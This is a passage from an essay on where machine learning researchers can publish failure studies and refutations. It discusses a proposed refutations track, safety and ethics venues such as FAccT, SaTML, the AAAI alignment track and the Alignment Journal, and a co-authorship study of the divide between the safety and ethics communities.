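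Researchers who want to criticize the habits of a whole field can submit to the NeurIPS position paper track. One example NeurIPS gives is a paper arguing that graph learning, the study of data about networks, will lose relevance because of poor benchmarks. The track received 969 submissions in 2026 and rejected 178 of them without review after checking for AI-written text, according to Sokolov and Kogan.

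Refutations fit these tracks least well. The table's audit of patients qualifies only because the mistake affects an evaluation. If a critic finds that a proof assumes its own conclusion, there is no evaluation to audit and no experiment to repeat. The main track could accept such a critique, but its reviewers would judge it by the same criteria as a new method.

### The proposal for a refutations track

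Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, starting with a pilot. They chose that name over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion, as they believe happened with model collapse. Other claims are too vague to test. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini complained that InstaHide's inventors had called their method private without defining the term, so nobody could prove that an attack had broken it.

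Anyone could submit, including researchers who want to criticize their own earlier papers. Reviewers would judge a submission by four standards:

- It must be rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check for themselves.
- It must address something central to the original paper, such as its main claim, method or assumptions.
- It must be constructive in tone and criticize the research, not the researchers.
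- It must be significant, which depends on how influential the original paper is and how much the critique changes people's understanding.

The second standard, that reviewers should reject submissions that only dispute attribution, could exclude one of the cases that Schaeffer and colleagues use to argue for the track. They cite Orabona's critique of a paper that won an ICML award in 2023. Orabona claimed that the paper's main contribution was already eight years old. This is largely a dispute about who deserves credit, but it also concerns whether the paper was new, so reviewers would need a clearer rule for such cases.

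Schaeffer and colleagues argue for a separate track partly because main-track reviewers often have no interest in the paper being criticized, and occasionally have ties to it. They add that anonymous review can be impractical, because a critic may need to cite a public exchange with the original researchers, such as a bug report under the critic's own name. This problem remains in the Evaluations and Datasets track, which now requires audits to be anonymous. They also suggest that a conference could link each accepted refutation to the original paper, as journals do with corrections, so that people who find one also find the other.

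Reviewers would protect the researchers being criticized by checking that they know about the objections and have had a proper chance to answer. The conference would publish their response. Schaeffer and colleagues think the original researchers should probably also have a special part in the review, perhaps over several rounds, but don't specify what it would be. The original researchers know the work best and can spot a critic's mistake quickly, but they also have the most to lose. Letting them comment on the submission without scoring it would use their knowledge without giving them a veto.

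Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a sample submission about a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025. They examined the paper's evidence, ran further experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence did not support its central claim.

Some people think conferences already do enough, because an important refutation can get into the main track and even win an award, as the one by Agarwal and others did. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that such papers are harder to get through review, but they support this with anecdotes, not acceptance rates. The case that conferences do enough has also grown stronger since they wrote in 2025, because NeurIPS has invited critical analyses in one track and failed reproductions in another.

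A second worry is that the track would make the field more hostile. Critics could nitpick, disguise personal attacks as science, or organize campaigns against researchers who wrote famous papers. The standards of substance and tone would stop some of this. The standard of significance might make the campaigns worse, because critics would have to focus on the most influential work. But it would also discourage them from choosing easy targets. Agents can now find apparent errors in hundreds of papers within weeks, and without such a rule a researcher could build a publication list by refuting papers that nobody reads. The drawback is that mistakes in obscure papers would remain uncorrected, even when someone has already found them.

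Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that reported that a defense against adversarial examples, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, was not robust, but later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. The proposed remedy is rigorous reviewing with several exchanges between authors and reviewers. The NeurIPS experiments with two committees give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Wrongly accepting a refutation damages the reputation of a named team, in addition to wasting readers' time as any wrongly accepted paper does.

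A separate track might also make refutations look like second-class work. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the opposite, because NeurIPS's prestige would make criticism respectable, and they cite the Datasets and Benchmarks track as a precedent. That track's place in the proceedings and its share of the awards support their expectation. But a refutations track may not grow as quickly, because a popular dataset brings its creators users and citations for years, while a successful refutation often gives people a reason to stop working on something.

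The Reproducibility Challenge is probably the better guide to how large a refutations track would be, and after eight years it supplied 16 papers. A track that small could still be worthwhile, since one sound critique of an influential paper can save many teams from building on a mistake.

NeurIPS's *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* describes a panel at the 2025 conference that discussed three position papers, including this one. The 2026 conference did not have a refutations track. Its new rules for evaluation and reproducibility papers cover some of the same work, but they do not provide for a link from the original paper to its critique or a formal right of reply for the criticized researchers. Even without a refutations track, NeurIPS could link each paper's page to any refutation of that paper that NeurIPS or TMLR has accepted.

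## Conferences and journals devoted to AI safety

Researchers who doubt that the main conferences will judge a failure study fairly can send it to a venue devoted to risk and harm. Such a venue can recruit reviewers who know the subject and tell them not to expect a better benchmark score. It can also accept evidence that few machine learning reviewers could assess. If the study of mole classifiers and rulers included interviews with dermatologists and a legal analysis of who is liable when a clinic's app misses a melanoma, its reviewers at NeurIPS might all be engineers.

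### FAccT and AIES

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), run by the computing society ACM, takes work from law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science. FAccT (2026) received 985 papers, 21% more than the year before, and accepted 325 (33%). Of these, 115 were mainly about evaluation, which includes audits of existing systems. Another 100 were mainly about law and policy, ethical and philosophical questions, or power and institutions.

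In 2026 FAccT also began letting authors revise their papers during review. It accepted 109 papers in the first round and requested revisions to 304 others within three and a half weeks. After revision it accepted 216 of those and rejected 88, so two-thirds of the accepted papers had been revised. This should help negative results in particular, because reviewers so often object that a check is missing. If a reviewer of the ruler study asked for the control with a blank strip, the authors could run it and add it to the paper, whereas at NeurIPS they could only describe it in their rebuttal.

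FAccT (2026) lets authors publish only an abstract, which leaves them free to send the full paper to a law review or a journal in their own field. Reviewers don't know which option the authors chose, and the conference holds both to the same standard.

FAccT's call for 2027 lists "risks, harms, and failures of computational systems" among its topics, but the conference excludes purely hypothetical concerns and work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing. These limits probably rule out a refutation of a theorem, and perhaps an experiment on whether a future model might deceive its makers.

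A similar conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), first met in 2018 with 57 papers (AIES, 2025). Its program chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy (AAAI, 2025). The *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) took papers until 21 May and promised decisions by 16 July, eight weeks later, which is less than half the time NeurIPS takes.

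### SaTML, IASEAI and the AAAI alignment track

The Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), run by the engineering society IEEE, held its fourth meeting in Munich in March 2026. It covers attacks on machine learning systems, defenses against them, privacy, fairness and verification. For the 2025 meeting, IEEE invited research papers with "new work, evidence, or ideas", so a paper could qualify with new evidence and no new method.

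SaTML also publishes papers that organize and assess a whole area of research. Under the call for its first meeting, circulated by the University of Washington's ECE department, such papers could "support or challenge long-held beliefs" with compelling evidence (UW ECE, 2022). A security equivalent of McGreivy and Hakim's review of weak baselines in fluid simulation would fit this category.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its second conference in 2026, aims to bring together research on safety and ethics. Safety here mostly means controlling very capable systems, while ethics mostly concerns bias and other present harms. But the call for papers tends to put the two in separate tracks, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Roytburg and Miller presented at the conference.

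The general conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has had an alignment track since 2025. The 2026 track published 106 papers, based on a count of the titles in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026). It is far smaller than the main track, for which AAAI (2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions.

Some of the 106 titles suggest failure studies, such as *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* and *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. But 11 mention a benchmark or benchmarking, and many others name a new method. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, for example, sounds more like the mole team's original paper than the study of rulers. An alignment track can evidently fill up with the same kinds of papers as any other track.

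### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal started in 2026 with invited submissions and planned to open to everyone in October. It publishes work on the scientific foundations of making very capable AI systems follow human values. Its founders think machine learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in capability and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers.

The Alignment Journal's main remedy is to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per review, with more for prompt or excellent reviews. It expects to spend about $3,000 per paper. Anyone can volunteer to review a particular submission, and a reviewer writes a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. Only a small venue could afford this, since at $3,000 per submission ICML would have spent about $74 million in 2026.

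The journal says it wants more negative results, including impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and refutations of published work. But a paper's main claim must matter beyond the particular model, dataset or benchmark it uses. The editors reject benchmark papers without review, as well as evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. They do welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced systems.

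The founders have shown less interest in other remedies for publication bias. In replies to readers of the Alignment Journal's first announcement, they said they had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments. One founder thought that accepting papers before the results are known was probably a low priority, because conceptual work is less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology. That is reasonable for proofs, but a theorist can leave a failed attempt at a proof unpublished as easily as an experimenter can leave a failed experiment.

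### Whether a negative finding is enough

The calls and review criteria differ in how they would treat a careful study whose only result is negative.

| Venue | What would help the study | What could still sink it |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT | Originality can lie in a new analysis or result | The result is already known, or has little to do with people or institutions |
| SaTML | New evidence counts as a contribution | The subject is not security, privacy or trustworthiness |
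| AAAI alignment track | From 2027, the criteria include a rigorous measurement or study | Reviewers also ask whether the evaluation proves the approach useful |
| Alignment Journal | The editors ask for negative results | The finding concerns only one model or dataset |

FAccT is the best fit for a routine failure study. On its review form, FAccT asks reviewers whether the results offer insights relevant to practitioners, policymakers or academics, while NeurIPS sets a high bar for originality and significance in its "Negative Results" category. FAccT (2026) also tells reviewers not to complain that a method is too simple or penalize a paper for not using the latest models. The second rule protects slow, careful work, but it could also lead reviewers to accept a study of a fault that newer systems no longer have.

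AAAI has moved in the same direction. Its 2026 track had four criteria, and the one on evaluation was whether a method or approach had proved its "utility" (AAAI, 2025). A negative result could pass only by helping people understand alignment better. For the February 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) kept the evaluation criterion and added a fifth, which credits a rigorous measurement, study, dataset, benchmark or tool. AAAI (2026) doesn't specify how reviewers should weigh the five, and a new benchmark satisfies the fifth just as well as a failure study does.

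The Alignment Journal is the most explicit about wanting negative results, but it would probably reject the ruler study without review. It might be interested in a proof that no classifier trained on a certain kind of data could avoid relying on rulers.

### What a separate venue costs the author

A specialist venue can improve a failure study's chance of acceptance. In the earlier invented comparison, such a study had a 15% chance per round and yielded 0.51 accepted papers per year of work. If it were submitted to FAccT first and had the average 33% chance of acceptance there, the yield would rise to 0.69.

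By the same figures, trying FAccT first helps only if a hiring committee values a FAccT paper at more than about 60% of a main-conference paper. Nobody has published data on how committees weigh the two. A department that advertises its number of NeurIPS papers may well value FAccT less, while a law school or a school of public policy may value it more. Committees probably discount papers least in AAAI's track, which is published in the proceedings of an established conference, and most in a new journal.

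A specialist venue may also mainly reach people who already care about the subject. When the Alignment Journal announced its plans on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the post assumed some of the LessWrong community's views and that other academics might not feel it was written for them. The founders said they wanted to connect the two groups and would use more conventional language.

Small fields also have few gatekeepers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped write the study of how scorers change safety benchmark results, co-chairs the AAAI track and is a senior editor of the journal. This isn't improper, and his own research suggests he takes careful evaluation seriously. But an author whose criticism offends a few senior people has fewer other places to submit work than an author at a conference with thousands of reviewers. Specialist venues are also short of reviewers. FAccT's 640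 reviewers had to write nearly 2,800 reviews in 2026, and some stopped responding partway through.

### Two communities that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller's study is the main evidence that research on risk has split into separate groups. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the results, which left 6,442 papers. They labeled each paper by the terms it matched and each author by the labels of their papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

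They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could be connected through a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

However, the method exaggerates the separation. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the co-authorship links, so writing a paper together pushes two people toward the same label. Under the strict definition, an author who has written only on safety could never share a paper with one who has written only on ethics, because the joint paper would count toward both their labels. Shuffling the labels removes both this effect and any real preference, so it can't distinguish between them. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together. Also, 51% of authors had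 a mixed label, which doesn't suggest two completely separate groups.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but their results table gives 88.1% for the top 5% of authors, measured by the shortest chains of co-authors that pass through them. The figure was almost the same, 86.4%, with shuffled labels. A few very prolific authors hold most research networks together, so this concentration is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

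Even if the separation is as large as reported, the study doesn't show that separate venues caused it. The results combine nine general conferences on AI or language processing with three specialist ones (FAccT, AIES and SaTML), so they can't show whether safety and ethics researchers collaborate more at the general conferences. The study doesn't compare collaboration before and after a specialist venue opened. Safety and ethics researchers often have different training, funders and views of which harms matter most, and they might have founded separate conferences because they already worked apart. The study also doesn't measure whether people who build new methods read either group's work.

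Roytburg and Miller want conferences to hold joint sessions where technical and social scientists must write together and mixed panels review the results. This could improve failure studies whatever caused the split. An engineer can measure how often a classifier misses melanomas but may not know whether a clinic's doctors would catch the mistake.

### Whether separate venues add failure studies or move them

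Specialist venues could also give reviewers at the main conferences an excuse to turn away safety papers, by saying that the work belongs at FAccT. The number of safety papers at those conferences has still grown rapidly, and most are by authors outside dedicated safety organizations. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because the count excluded ethics, which FAccT and AIES lean toward, and the number might have grown faster without specialist venues.

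Submission histories would be better evidence. In 2026 FAccT moved its reviewing to OpenReview, which NeurIPS also uses, so the organizers could check how many of FAccT's failure studies a main conference had already rejected. These papers may still be a gain, since they might otherwise never have been published.

Researchers could use AAAI's alignment track to test whether a dedicated track increases the total number of failure studies or only moves them. Suppose AAAI published 40 failure studies in the year before the track opened and 60 two years later, with 35 in the main track and 25 in the alignment track. If similar conferences without such a track also published 50% more failure studies over the same period, the new track probably only moved papers. If the number elsewhere stayed flat, the track probably added about 20. Counting failure studies would require reading full papers, not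 just abstracts.
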